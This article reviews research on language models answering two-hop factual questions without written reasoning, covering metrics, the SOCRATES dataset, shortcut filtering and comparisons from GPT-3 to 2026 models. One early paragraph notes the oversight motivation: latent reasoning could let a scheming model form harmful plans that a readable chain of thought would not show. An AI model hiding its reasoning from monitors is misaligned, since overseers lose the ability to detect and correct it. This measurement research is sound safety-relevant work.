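# Two-hop factual questions answered without written reasoning, from GPT-3 to the frontier models of 2026

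## Two-hop questions and how accuracy is measured without written reasoning

Answering a two-hop question requires two facts in sequence. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) uses the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The first fact is that John Lennon performed the song, and the second is that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon is the intermediate answer, which the question doesn't state and which researchers call the bridge entity. In symbols, a relation r₁ (performer) leads from the first entity e₁ (*Imagine*) to the bridge entity e₂ (Lennon), and a relation r₂ (spouse) leads from e₂ to the answer e₃ (Ono), so e₃ = r₂(r₁(e₁)).

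Large language models answer these questions well when they can write down the middle step first, which is called chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning. Without it, accuracy often falls sharply. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, got 92.8% of one set of two-hop questions right with a chain of thought and 7.6% when it had to answer immediately. Both figures cover only questions for which the model knew both individual facts. The 7.6% is not a general estimate, because the middle step in most of the questions was a year, such as a person's year of birth, and those questions turned out to be unusually hard. A test that requires an immediate answer is called a "no-CoT" test, and latent reasoning means reaching an answer through internal computation without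 writing out the intermediate steps.

This small task has drawn attention for practical reasons. Answers without a chain of thought take less compute to generate. A model that really combines its facts might also apply a correction to one fact to everything that depends on it, which matters to people who try to edit a model's knowledge. Balesni and colleagues were interested in oversight. People can read a chain of thought but not internal computation, so if a model needs to write out its reasoning to combine two facts, the much longer reasoning behind a harmful plan would probably have to appear in text too. They add that trivia questions are a rough proxy for such reasoning, since the facts a scheming model would need may already be in its prompt.

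### Why answering at once is a different test

A language model produces text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. To choose each token, the model passes its input through a stack of layers in a run called a forward pass. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models since GPT-3, the layers run in a fixed order, and information doesn't travel back from a later layer to an earlier one within a pass.

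This order matters for two-hop questions. Earlier research suggests that a transformer stores a given fact in a few neighbouring layers. Balesni and colleagues point out that, in that case, the two lookups succeed only when the first fact is stored in an earlier layer than the second. Suppose the model stores "the performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon" around layer 20 and "the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono" around layer 10. By the time it has identified Lennon, it has already passed the layers where it could look up his spouse. If facts were scattered evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and more often if the model stored some facts in several places. Storage order alone therefore would not explain an accuracy far below 50%.

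A chain of thought avoids this problem. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and finding the spouse becomes an ordinary single-fact question. Yang and colleagues conjecture that this is the main reason written reasoning helps so much, and two of their observations fit the idea. When they told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, to think step by step only internally and gave it a hint about which intermediate fact to use, it got 6.1% of the questions right, no better than before. When the same model wrote out a chain of thought and still failed, it had written the wrong bridge entity in 96.0% of cases.

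Accuracy on factual questions does not generally fall like this. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, models did almost as well answering directly as reasoning first, except where the question or the response contained an equals sign. A typical exam question of this sort needs one lookup or several independent ones, whereas a two-hop question needs a second lookup that cannot begin until the first has finished.

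Latent reasoning also matters when a chain of thought is available. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) treats latent reasoning and chain-of-thought reasoning as independent abilities, so a model that can take two hops per written step could, in principle, reason twice as deep as a model that takes one hop per step, using a chain of thought of the same length.

### Preventing and checking written reasoning

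The easiest way to get an answer without written reasoning is to ask for one in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues asked for "a single noun phrase, without any reasoning". This doesn't always work with instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests and tend to write out steps by default. Yang and colleagues tried several formats by hand and settled on the one that best suppressed written steps. It gives the model an unfinished sentence ending in a blank, with the instruction "Write down only what goes in the blank. Do not explain your answer."

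Other methods leave the model less room to reason in writing. Some developers let researchers write the opening words of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a study of mathematics problems, Greenblatt (2025) began the replies of Anthropic's models with "Answer:", so that whatever came next had to be the answer. For models that do not accept a prefilled reply, he put the same word at the end of the question, which is a weaker control because the model can still open its reply some other way. Researchers can also cap the output at a few tokens, which leaves room for a name but very little for a derivation. Models whose parameters are public allow stricter control. In their fine-tuning experiments, Balesni and colleagues let such models produce only tokens that belonged to one of the valid answers. This rules out written steps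 entirely, but it turns an open question into a multiple-choice one, which the model is more likely to get right by chance.

Researchers then check the responses for written reasoning. Yang and colleagues searched every correct response for the bridge entity. If a model was asked for a national anthem and wrote that the country was India before naming the anthem, they dropped the question from the score. They also dropped responses that listed several candidate answers. Counting such responses as wrong instead would change the score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 20 correctly at once, 10 correctly after writing the bridge entity, and 70 wrongly. Its accuracy is 20 out of 90, or 22.2%, if the ten are dropped, and 20% if they are counted as wrong.

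Accuracy without written reasoning is harder to measure in reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long chain of thought before they reply, often in a channel the user cannot see. A one-word reply from such a model doesn't show that it answered without reasoning first. Balesni and colleagues left out OpenAI's o-series, an early family of reasoning models, because they could not always switch the reasoning off. When a model does allow reasoning to be switched off, researchers rely on the count of reasoning tokens reported by the developer's interface. For *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), researchers set the OpenAI model's reasoning effort to low and told it that it was in "immediate-recall mode" and had to give the final answer as its first token. They recorded zero hidden reasoning tokens.

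That is decent evidence, but it depends on the developer reporting the model's reasoning accurately. Unreported reasoning would inflate the score, and a prompt that suppresses reasoning the model was trained to produce might lower it. Neither error arises for GPT-3, because it had no default reasoning to switch off. Part of any measured difference between an old model and a new one could therefore come from the suppression.

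### Raw accuracy, latent composability and the compositionality gap

Studies of two-hop questions report three different quantities, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from mixing them up. In this literature a model "knows" a fact if it answers the corresponding single-fact question correctly. Let N be the number of two-hop questions in a test, R the number the model answers correctly, K the number for which it knows both single facts, and M the number it answers correctly among those K. Then:

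raw accuracy = R / N

latent composability = M / K

compositionality gap = (K − M) / K = 1 − latent composability

Raw accuracy is the share of all two-hop questions that the model gets right. Latent composability is the share it gets right among those whose two facts it knows. Yang and colleagues exclude from this measure any question that the model could have answered by guessing or after writing down the bridge entity. The compositionality gap is the share the model gets wrong among questions whose two facts it knows. Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still uses it as the standard statement of the problem. Short definitions of the gap often don't specify the denominator. Here it is K, the number of questions with both facts known. A gap computed over all N questions would be smaller.

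The first two measures are linked:

R / N = (K / N) × (M / K) + (R − M) / N

Raw accuracy can thus rise because the model knows more facts, because it composes known facts more often, or because it gets more answers right without knowing both facts. The last kind of gain is somewhat suspect, because a model that answers a two-hop question correctly but misses one of the single facts may have guessed, used a shortcut, or known more than the single-fact test showed.

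Suppose two hypothetical models are tested on 1,000 questions and the last term is zero for both. Model A has learned both facts for 50% of the questions and composes them for 40% of those questions. Model B has learned both facts for 90% and composes them for 25% of its share.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with both facts known | 500 | 900 |
| Two-hop questions answered correctly | 200 | 225 |
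| Raw accuracy | 20% | 22.5% |
| Latent composability | 40% | 25% |
| Compositionality gap | 60% | 75% |

If B is the successor of A, the new generation has gained 2.5 points of raw accuracy and lost 15 points of latent composability. The new model is right more often, but latent composability, which measures how well it joins facts internally, has declined.

B may be no worse than A at combining facts, even though it scores 25% to A's 40%. B's 900 questions include 400 for which A could not recall both facts. These probably involve more obscure facts, which may be harder to combine. If B can recall every fact that A can, it might answer 200 of A's 500 questions correctly, as A did, plus 25 of the other 400. Both models would then score 40% on the 500 questions they share, and B's average would be lower only because the facts it added brought harder questions into the denominator. Yang and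 colleagues guard against this with comparative latent composability, which they compute only over questions whose single facts every compared model can recall. The drawback is that adding an early model that recalls fewer facts shrinks the shared set towards the best-known ones.

### Shortcuts and lucky guesses

None of these measures shows by itself that a model used the bridge entity. The model may have taken a shortcut, which is a way to reach the right answer without the bridge entity. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives the example "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?" The bridge entity is Justin Bieber and the answer is Pattie Mallette, but a model might produce Mallette's name without using Justin Bieber in the computation. The *Imagine* question has the same weakness, because texts about the song often mention Yoko Ono.

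Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In one, the model has learned an association between the first entity and the answer. Their example asks the model to complete a sentence saying which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. Johansson is American, and many documents mention her together with her country, so a model can answer correctly without knowing when she was born. Part of a name can also suggest the answer. For example, "Washington" in "University of Washington" can lead a model to the American national anthem without it recalling where the university is.

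In the other kind, the model associates the wording of the relation with the answer. After "hosted in the country of", the United States is a likely answer whoever the person is. This is close to guessing, and the accuracy a model can get by guessing depends on how many answers are plausible. One two-hop task in *Physics of Language Models* supplies its facts in the prompt and has three possible years as answers, so random choice scores 33.3%.

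To find associations between wording and answer, researchers remove part of the question and ask again. If the model still names the United States when "the person" replaces Johansson's name, they discard the question for that model. Balesni and colleagues did the same with questions that lacked either the first entity or the first relation. Associations between the first entity and the answer are harder to detect because most developers keep their training data private. Yang and colleagues instead searched about 4.8 billion public documents and kept only questions whose first entity and answer never appeared together in any of them. Using the resulting dataset, SOCRATES, and their exclusion rules, they measured a latent composability about a third of that on a comparable dataset without such precautions.

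That factor of three suggests that shortcuts can matter a lot, but it is a less reliable measure of how many correct answers relied on them, because the filters also discard some that didn't. A model may have worked out an answer it could also have guessed, and two names can appear in the same document without the model learning to connect them. A search of public documents also can't prove that a private training set never put the two names together. Some researchers avoid the issue by inventing facts and training a model further on them. This rules out prior associations, but models may not handle such facts the way they handle those learned in ordinary pretraining.

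### What a fair comparison between generations needs

To show that one generation of models answers two-hop questions better than another, a comparison must at least use the same questions, prompt and scoring for both. The answers must also stay the same over time, because models of different generations learned from data that ends at different dates. Yang and colleagues excluded spouses and chief executives for this reason. Prompts need to match because even filler tokens, such as a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question, can change a score. Scoring methods differ too. Yang and colleagues accepted any response that contained a recognised name of the answer, whereas Balesni and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the responses of the models they tested on real-world facts. In practice, test conditions often change as models change. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different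 system prompt from the one used for earlier models, and drew one answer per question instead of eight. The paper considers these changes unlikely to have harmed the analysis, and a large gap between models would probably survive them, though a gap of two or three points might not.

The comparison also needs each model's accuracy on the single facts. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a rise in raw accuracy means that the newer model composes facts better or has memorised more of them. Reporting composability for each model separately does not resolve this either. Balesni and colleagues scored each of 19 models on the questions whose facts that model knew, so the percentages for any two models cover partly different questions.

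Leaked answers tend to favour newer models, because published test sets have had more time to enter their training data. Greenblatt found a clear case in mathematics, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right on three well-known sources of competition problems with no written reasoning. Its accuracy did not depend on how hard the problems were. Memorised answers are the likely explanation, since a model that was really calculating would fail more often on harder problems. The same check can be applied to two-hop questions. Accuracy should drop when the individual facts are obscure, and should be close to the guessing rate when the model does not know them.

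Finally, the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which made the overall estimate very unreliable. The short-answer benchmarks gave a time horizon of 150 minutes, but adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of longer tasks, with an assumed score of zero on each, reduced it to about 19 minutes. Scores near the bottom also make models hard to compare. In *Physics of Language Models*, most models scored close to the 33.3% expected from random guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, so there was very little basis for ranking their designs.

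## Benchmarks of natural facts, from the GPT-3 family to GPT-4o

Most accounts of two-hop questions start with the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. Press and colleagues tested these models on a question set called Compositional Celebrities and used the results to define the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, write that the questions cover celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, that each takes two steps of factual recall, and that the models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall separately. Balesni and colleagues also report that Press and colleagues found a significant gap in several models.

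Later papers define the gap differently. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy, whereas Balesni and colleagues count the two-hop questions that a model fails even though it can answer both halves. Suppose a model answers 70% of single-fact questions and knows both facts for 50 out of 100 two-hop questions. It gets 40 of those 50 right and the other 60 questions wrong. Its accuracy drops by 30 points, from 70% to 40%, but it fails only 20% of the questions whose facts it knows. A GPT-3 figure is therefore comparable with a later one only if both papers computed the same measure.

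### Weaknesses of the GPT-3 baseline

The main weakness of Compositional Celebrities is that it allows many shortcuts. Yang and colleagues found the first entity and the answer together in a public corpus for 85.3% of its questions. People write a lot about celebrities, and often mention things connected with them in the same text. A model trained on similar text could have learned many of the answers without using the bridge entity.

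The 85.3% figure shows only that GPT-3 could have taken shortcuts. The gap is probably real, because shortcuts mostly add correct answers, and without them the models would probably have failed more of the questions. The size of the gap is much less certain, and so is any comparison with a later model on the same questions.

Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions, and the first entity and the answer appear together in its training text for 85 of them. An older model gets 51 of the 85 right and 3 of the other 15, so its compositionality gap is 46%. A newer model has memorised more associations and gets 68 of the 85 right, but still only 3 of the 15. Its gap is 17 points lower, at 29%, even though it is no better on the questions where it can't rely on a memorised association between the first entity and the answer.

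Another weakness is that a model asked each single-fact question only once may appear to know a fact that it recalls under just one wording. Yu and colleagues therefore required models to answer the single questions correctly and to give consistent answers across several paraphrases. In their tests of models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the extra requirement removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed the single questions. It also lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which suggests that some apparent failures to combine facts were due to unreliable recall.

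This could matter a lot for GPT-3, which was originally a base model, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. All three base models that Yu and colleagues tested gave stable, correct answers to fewer than 15% of the single-fact probes, against 79–90% for the instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models. The base models may have had trouble with the answer format as well as the facts, and the questions were about dates, so the result may not carry over to questions about celebrities. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that "knows both facts" meant the same thing for GPT-3 as it does for a modern chat model.

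### How Yang and colleagues built SOCRATES

SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning", is the most careful attempt to remove these problems from a test of natural facts. Yang and colleagues described it in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) and revised the paper in 2025. They tested 41 models on the dataset, which has 7,232 cases.

Yang and colleagues started from Wikidata, a public database that records facts as pairs of entities joined by a relation. Two such facts make a two-hop question when the answer to one is the subject of the other. For example, a person's year of birth leads to an event in that year, and the event to a place or a winner. They chose relations and facts so that a model was unlikely to reach the answer without combining the two facts.

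Yang and colleagues then searched about 4.8 billion documents from several pretraining corpora for any that mentioned both the first entity and the answer. They searched for combinations of aliases, because a search for only the main pair of names could miss a document that links the two. For example, if a person has three recorded names and the answer has four, there are 12 pairs to look for. For some cases they also used Google Search.

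The remaining filters depend on the model. Yang and colleagues asked each model the two single-fact questions and kept a case only if the model answered both correctly. They also removed cases that the model could guess from part of the question and cases where it wrote out the bridge entity before the answer. All 41 models started from the same 7,232 cases, but each one's latent composability was measured on a somewhat different subset.

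Composability was about three times as high on the comparison dataset that lacked these precautions. If the same factor held for GPT-4o, its composability would be about 23% on a benchmark without the precautions, compared with 7.6% on SOCRATES. Press and colleagues had no comparable filter, and the 85.3% overlap suggests that their scores could be similarly inflated, though the overlap alone doesn't show by how much.

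The filter also makes the questions in SOCRATES less typical of those people ask, because it keeps only pairs of entities that never appear together in those 4.8 billion documents. The benchmark is a good test of whether a model can combine facts without relying on text that mentions both entities, but a poor guide to how often it will answer everyday two-hop questions correctly. In everyday use, a model can also reach the right answer by recalling an association between the two entities.

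### Countries and years as bridge entities

Overall scores were very low, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.4% and GPT-4o at 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% with written reasoning, so badly worded questions or wrong answers in the dataset can't explain its low score without it.

The average combines very different results for different kinds of question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 82.6% right and GPT-4o 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country, but only 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year.

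| Latent composability | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country as bridge entity | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year as bridge entity | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All SOCRATES questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The country result is the strongest evidence from natural facts that 2024 models could do two-hop reasoning without writing anything down. The questions had passed the co-occurrence search and the guessing checks, and the models still got more than four out of five right. Leftover shortcuts alone can't easily explain this, although the search can't cover private training data.

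Both models routinely combined facts for countries but almost never for years, so this isn't an ability that a model simply has or lacks. The explanation from layer order doesn't fit well either, because it predicts about 50% or more for both kinds of question. That might account for the result on countries, but not for 5.7% on years.

It is not yet known why years are so much harder. Countries are far more prominent as entities. The name "India" appears in many contexts, from which a model learns many things about the country, whereas a year is a number shared by thousands of unrelated people and events. A model may therefore form a usable internal representation of "India" when asked about someone born there, but not of "1984" when asked about someone born that year. The internal measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest this, since they detected the bridge entity more often inside the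 models on the kinds of question the models answered well.

### How the mix of questions sets the overall score

About 96% of the cases in SOCRATES have a year as the bridge entity and about 2% have a country. With numbers like these, the overall score is almost entirely a score for years. If wᵢ is the share of questions with bridge type i, and cᵢ is a model's latent composability on that type, then

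overall composability = Σ wᵢcᵢ

For GPT-4o, the two main types contribute

0.96 × 5.7% + 0.02 × 84.5% ≈ 5.5% + 1.7% = 7.2%

The remaining 2% of cases have other kinds of bridge entity and account for most of the difference between 7.2% and the reported 7.6%. The same sum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 8.1%, compared with a reported 8.4%. These sums are approximate because the shares were calculated from the whole dataset rather than from the cases whose facts each model knew.

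The 96% share for years probably results from how the dataset was made and is not a general property of two-hop questions. Wikidata lists birth years for a huge number of people, and a year leads to events that have no other connection with the person, so these questions tend to pass the co-occurrence search. When the bridge is a country, texts about the person or place often mention the answer too, and the search removes the question. A different choice of relations would have produced a different mix of questions and a very different headline result.

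Here is what the two models would score on sets that contained only countries and years, in various proportions, if their composability on each type stayed the same:

| Share of questions with a country as bridge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| 25% | 25.7% | 25.4% |
| 50% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| 100% | 82.6% | 84.5% |

With an even mix, GPT-4o would score about 45%, six times its reported result. The ranking also depends on the mix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads on SOCRATES, but GPT-4o would overtake it if countries made up more than about a third of the questions.

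That change of ranking could easily be chance, because it rests on a lead of 1.9 points on countries, and 2% of 7,232 is only about 145 questions. At an accuracy of 84.5%, the standard error on 145 questions is about three percentage points, and it is larger if a model did not know all the facts. The gap of more than 75 points between countries and years is too large to be chance.

A benchmark's mix of bridge entities can also create the appearance of progress between model generations or hide real progress. If 10% of the questions in a new benchmark were country questions, compared with 2% in an old one, GPT-4o would score more than six points higher on the new one. If a successor to GPT-4o got every country question in SOCRATES right, its overall score would rise by only about 0.3 points. To compare generations, researchers need to keep the mix fixed and, preferably, report results separately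 for each type of bridge entity.

### Larger models and other families

Among the 41 models, larger ones tended to do better, but the overall gains were small. The first version of the paper also reports that the benefit of scale differed a lot between types of bridge entity. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since a family of models could go from 40% to 80% on countries as it grew and still gain less than one point overall on SOCRATES.

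Yang and colleagues also found that composability rose roughly linearly with the number of single facts a model knew. Both could result from more parameters and more training, so the trend doesn't show that learning more facts makes a model better at combining them. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave Llama 3 3B, a small open model from Meta, 18 kinds of two-step task, and tested whether it solved more of the combined questions on tasks where it could do more of the single steps. They found no correlation (r² = 0.00). Depending on the task, the model failed between 20% and 100% of the questions for which it could do every step. So a small model's knowledge of the facts is a very weak predictor of which kinds of two-step question it can answer, even if models that know more do better on average.

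The same paper has the clearest figures on size. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a wider range of models on four tasks with 100 examples each, and computed the compositionality gap over the examples for which a model could do all the single steps:

| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 74% |
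| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |

For Llama 3, the gap fell by 33 points as the number of parameters grew about 400-fold, an average of roughly 13 points per tenfold increase. Most of the drop came among the smaller models. Each further increase in size helped less, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o did no better than the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which is much less capable on most other tests.

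Only two of the four tasks are about facts. One is to name the capital of the country a park is in, and the other is to give the birth year of a book's author. The remaining two are translating the opposite of a word into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number before doubling it. An improvement in arithmetic would therefore narrow the average gap without any change in factual recall.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also prompted the model differently from Press and colleagues, who used full questions. They gave it ten solved examples of the same task, each a bare input and output, and then a new input. The examples show what kind of answer is expected, so after ten parks paired with ten capitals, a model that associates Mount Rainier with the United States could answer "Washington, D.C." by direct association. They did not search for documents that mention the park and the capital together. They found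 many correct answers with no detectable trace of the bridge entity inside the model.

GPT-4o's gap is therefore 49% in Khandelwal and Pavlick's paper and 92.4% on SOCRATES, where a composability of 7.6% leaves 92.4% of the known facts uncombined. Both figures are correct, but the papers test different bridge entities. None of Khandelwal and Pavlick's four tasks has a year as its bridge entity (the book task has a year only as its answer), and one has a country. This difference alone could explain most of the disagreement, and the lack of a shortcut filter in their tasks would also make their gap smaller.

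With up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18% on the same four tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31%. Both models reasoned in writing, so these results don't belong in a comparison of latent reasoning. They do show that part of the gap on these tasks has causes other than the lack of written steps, since reasoning reduced the gap for DeepSeek's models only from 41% to 31%.

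### Why these results do not form a series over time

SOCRATES is well suited to comparing models of different sizes and from different developers at about the same date, because they all answered questions from the same pool, in the same format, under the same exclusion rules. Its results aren't directly comparable with the GPT-3 results, which came from different questions with a different mix of bridge entities and no co-occurrence filter. Subtracting one gap from the other would mostly measure the difference between the tests. GPT-4o's 7.6% also isn't comparable with GPT-4's 9.7% in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, which uses a third set of questions.

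Balesni and colleagues came closest to producing a series of comparable results for this period, by running a single set of real-world questions on models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.5. They also tested Anthropic's models from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They drew samples of 1,500 questions from a collection of 71,569 that Biran and colleagues had compiled. A typical question is who founded the record label of a band called The Centurians.

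Models were more accurate with a chain of thought than without one, but Balesni and colleagues thought the difference "may be reducing with model scale". Without written reasoning, many of the models scored zero in most categories of question. As in the SOCRATES result, a model's average seems to combine a few kinds of question that it can answer with many that it can't.

This is only suggestive evidence about differences between model generations. Balesni and colleagues tested a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, and the newest model in their study, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, so the comparison covers only about 15 months of releases. It also mixes small and large models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of release date from that of model size. They removed questions that a model could answer from part of the wording, but they did not search for documents that mentioned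 the first entity and the answer together. They warn that the models may have memorised some answers, and a larger model would probably have memorised more.

### Natural-fact tests after GPT-4o

There appears to be no published run of SOCRATES on models from 2025 or 2026. Later papers cite it but use their own questions. Even a partial rerun that scored countries and years separately would show, as no new dataset can, whether the models that followed GPT-4o are any better at the year questions that GPT-4o nearly always failed.

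Yu and colleagues, for example, cite SOCRATES for its finding that success depends on the type of entity, but their benchmark consists of 390 questions about dates and the order of events. The simplest ones, such as whether the telephone or flight came first, need two facts. A model can look up both dates at the same time and compare them. There is no bridge entity, so these are not two-hop questions in the sense of the *Imagine* example.

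In these results, three models that were almost equally reliable on single facts (88–90%) had very different failure rates on the simplest questions. Qwen3-8B failed none, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12%, and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%. Each model was tested on only 17 to 25 of these questions, and the models differ in more than their training method. But if the pattern is real, post-training can make models of similar size and knowledge perform very differently. A trend between generations could then reflect changes in training as much as growth in scale.

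*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) is a closer successor to SOCRATES. It uses chains of Wikidata facts built from 30 relations, such as director, founder and birth year, with 200 chains of each length. It tested three recent open models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning switched off, and scored each model only on chains for which it could recall every fact. The models answered between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions correctly.

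The 2026 models' much higher scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 7.6%. Detkov and colleagues give the example "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", in which the bridge entity is a famous person and the answer is a year. They report a single score for all two-hop chains, with no breakdown by type of bridge entity. GPT-4o would already have scored about 45% on an even mix of countries and years, which is within the range of the 2026 models. These scores are therefore consistent with either a large amount of progress or almost none.

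Their protection against shortcuts is also weaker. Detkov and colleagues removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in it, or if an entity's name appeared within the name of an earlier one. This catches the most obvious cases, but two names can occur together in thousands of documents without a direct link in Wikidata, especially when the entities are popular, as they are in these chains. Yang and colleagues' filter would probably have removed many of these questions.

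As a control for ImplicitHop, Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt, replaced every name with an invented one, and mixed in 16 other chains as decoys. All three models then answered every two-hop question correctly, again with reasoning off. So these models can take two steps internally when the prompt contains the facts, but have difficulty doing it with facts from memory. In a similar test by Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 88.9% of the combined questions, even though the prompt contained the facts and the model could answer each part. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a much smaller and older model and its tasks involved invented family trees, positions and numbers.

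Newer models have learned from text that the original SOCRATES co-occurrence search did not cover, and the dataset is now public, with each question next to its answer. A high score from a 2026 model could therefore mean that it combines facts better than GPT-4o did, or that the test was in its training data. To tell which, researchers would need to extend the search to recent text and ideally add new questions of the same types that were unpublished when the models were trained.

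## One question set across generations, from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro

Ryan Greenblatt tested several generations of models on the same two-hop questions, a comparison that SOCRATES and its successors don't provide. He published the results in January 2026 as *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. He used a new set of questions about natural facts and the prompting method from his earlier study of mathematics problems. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%.

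How much of this big rise reflects a better ability to combine facts depends on the questions and on a couple of results that don't fit a steady climb.

### Questions built around numbers

A typical question from the set is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall Nikola Tesla's age at death, which is the bridge entity, and then the element with that atomic number.

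Most of the questions begin like this, with a fact whose answer is a whole number. It may be the atomic number of an element, a person's age at death, or the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives or in its own legislature. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote some trivia questions with numerical answers for the purpose, such as how many plays Shakespeare wrote. A template then turns the number, X, into a second question:

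| Second question | Type of answer |
|---|---|
| Which element has atomic number X? | Element |
| Which US state was number X to join the union? | State |
| Who won a given award in the year 1900 + X? | Person |

The awards are Miss America, the four Oscars for acting, and the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, literature and peace. For the Nobel Prizes, Greenblatt used only years with a single winner.

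Some two-hop questions start from a number or a year and require two lookups from there. One asks for the motto of the state that was number 35 to join the union, and another asks on what day of the month the Best Actress winner for a film released in 1966 was born. The bridge entity is a state in the first question and a person in the second. Greenblatt also joined the same pieces into chains of three and four hops, but never used the same type of template twice in one question.

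Greenblatt printed ten random two-hop questions as examples. Seven have a number as the bridge entity, two have a state and one has a person. This mix matters because Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, tested on SOCRATES, combined facts through a country about 15 times as often as through a year. If ages and atomic numbers are as difficult as years, Greenblatt's set consists mainly of a kind of question that 2024 models nearly always failed, and a high score is harder to attribute to an easy mix. But they may not be as difficult, since there are far fewer of them and each element has its own number, whereas thousands of people share a year of birth.

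### Guesses, familiar phrases and shortcuts

Greenblatt chose templates with many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%. He applied the same rule to the intermediate values. As a check, he points to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, which scored very low even though it is presumably decent at guessing.

The guessing rate makes the most difference to GPT-4. Suppose a model works out a share c of the answers and guesses the rest with a 5% success rate. Its score p is then

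p = c + 0.05 × (1 − c), so c = (p − 0.05) / 0.95

This gives c = 4.9% for GPT-4, 27.4% for Opus 4 and 57.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. About half of GPT-4's correct answers could therefore be luck. If so, Gemini 3 Pro worked out nearly 12 times as many answers as GPT-4, although its raw score is only about six times as high.

A model with partial information can guess better than this. A vague memory that Tesla lived to an old age, for example, is enough to rule out most of the elements. Such guesses could account for some of any model's correct answers, but they can't easily produce 60% accuracy. A model would have to narrow most questions down to one or two candidates, which is already most of what answering them requires.

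Another risk is that a question looks like two hops but takes only one. Greenblatt's example is the phrase "17th US president", which appears next to Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model can treat it as another way of writing the name, probably within its first few layers. A question about the 17th president's birthday would then need only one lookup. Greenblatt left such questions out, but he used his judgement, not a test, to decide which phrases were too familiar. The questions about states seem the most doubtful, because "number 35 to join the union" is close to "the 35th state", a phrase that articles about states use a lot.

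Any leftover one-hop questions would raise every model's score, so they would affect the level of the results more than the trend.

Greenblatt also tried to pair unrelated facts. Yang and colleagues searched for documents that mention the first entity and the answer together. Greenblatt did not, but most of his questions need that check less. Plenty of documents mention both a given state and a given element, but none of them would lead a model to connect the state's number of seats with that element, and the state's name will also have appeared beside dozens of other elements in the training data. A model is more likely to be able to answer the motto questions without combining two separate facts, because an encyclopedia article often gives both a state's motto and its place in the order of admission.

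Greenblatt wrote the questions for this study after the models were trained, so, unlike with older benchmarks, the models can't have memorised them.

### Which facts the models knew

With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, and more than 95% at every chain length. Greenblatt judged the failures to be the model's mistakes rather than errors in the answer key. A model with the same knowledge that reasoned perfectly without writing anything out should therefore score about 97%.

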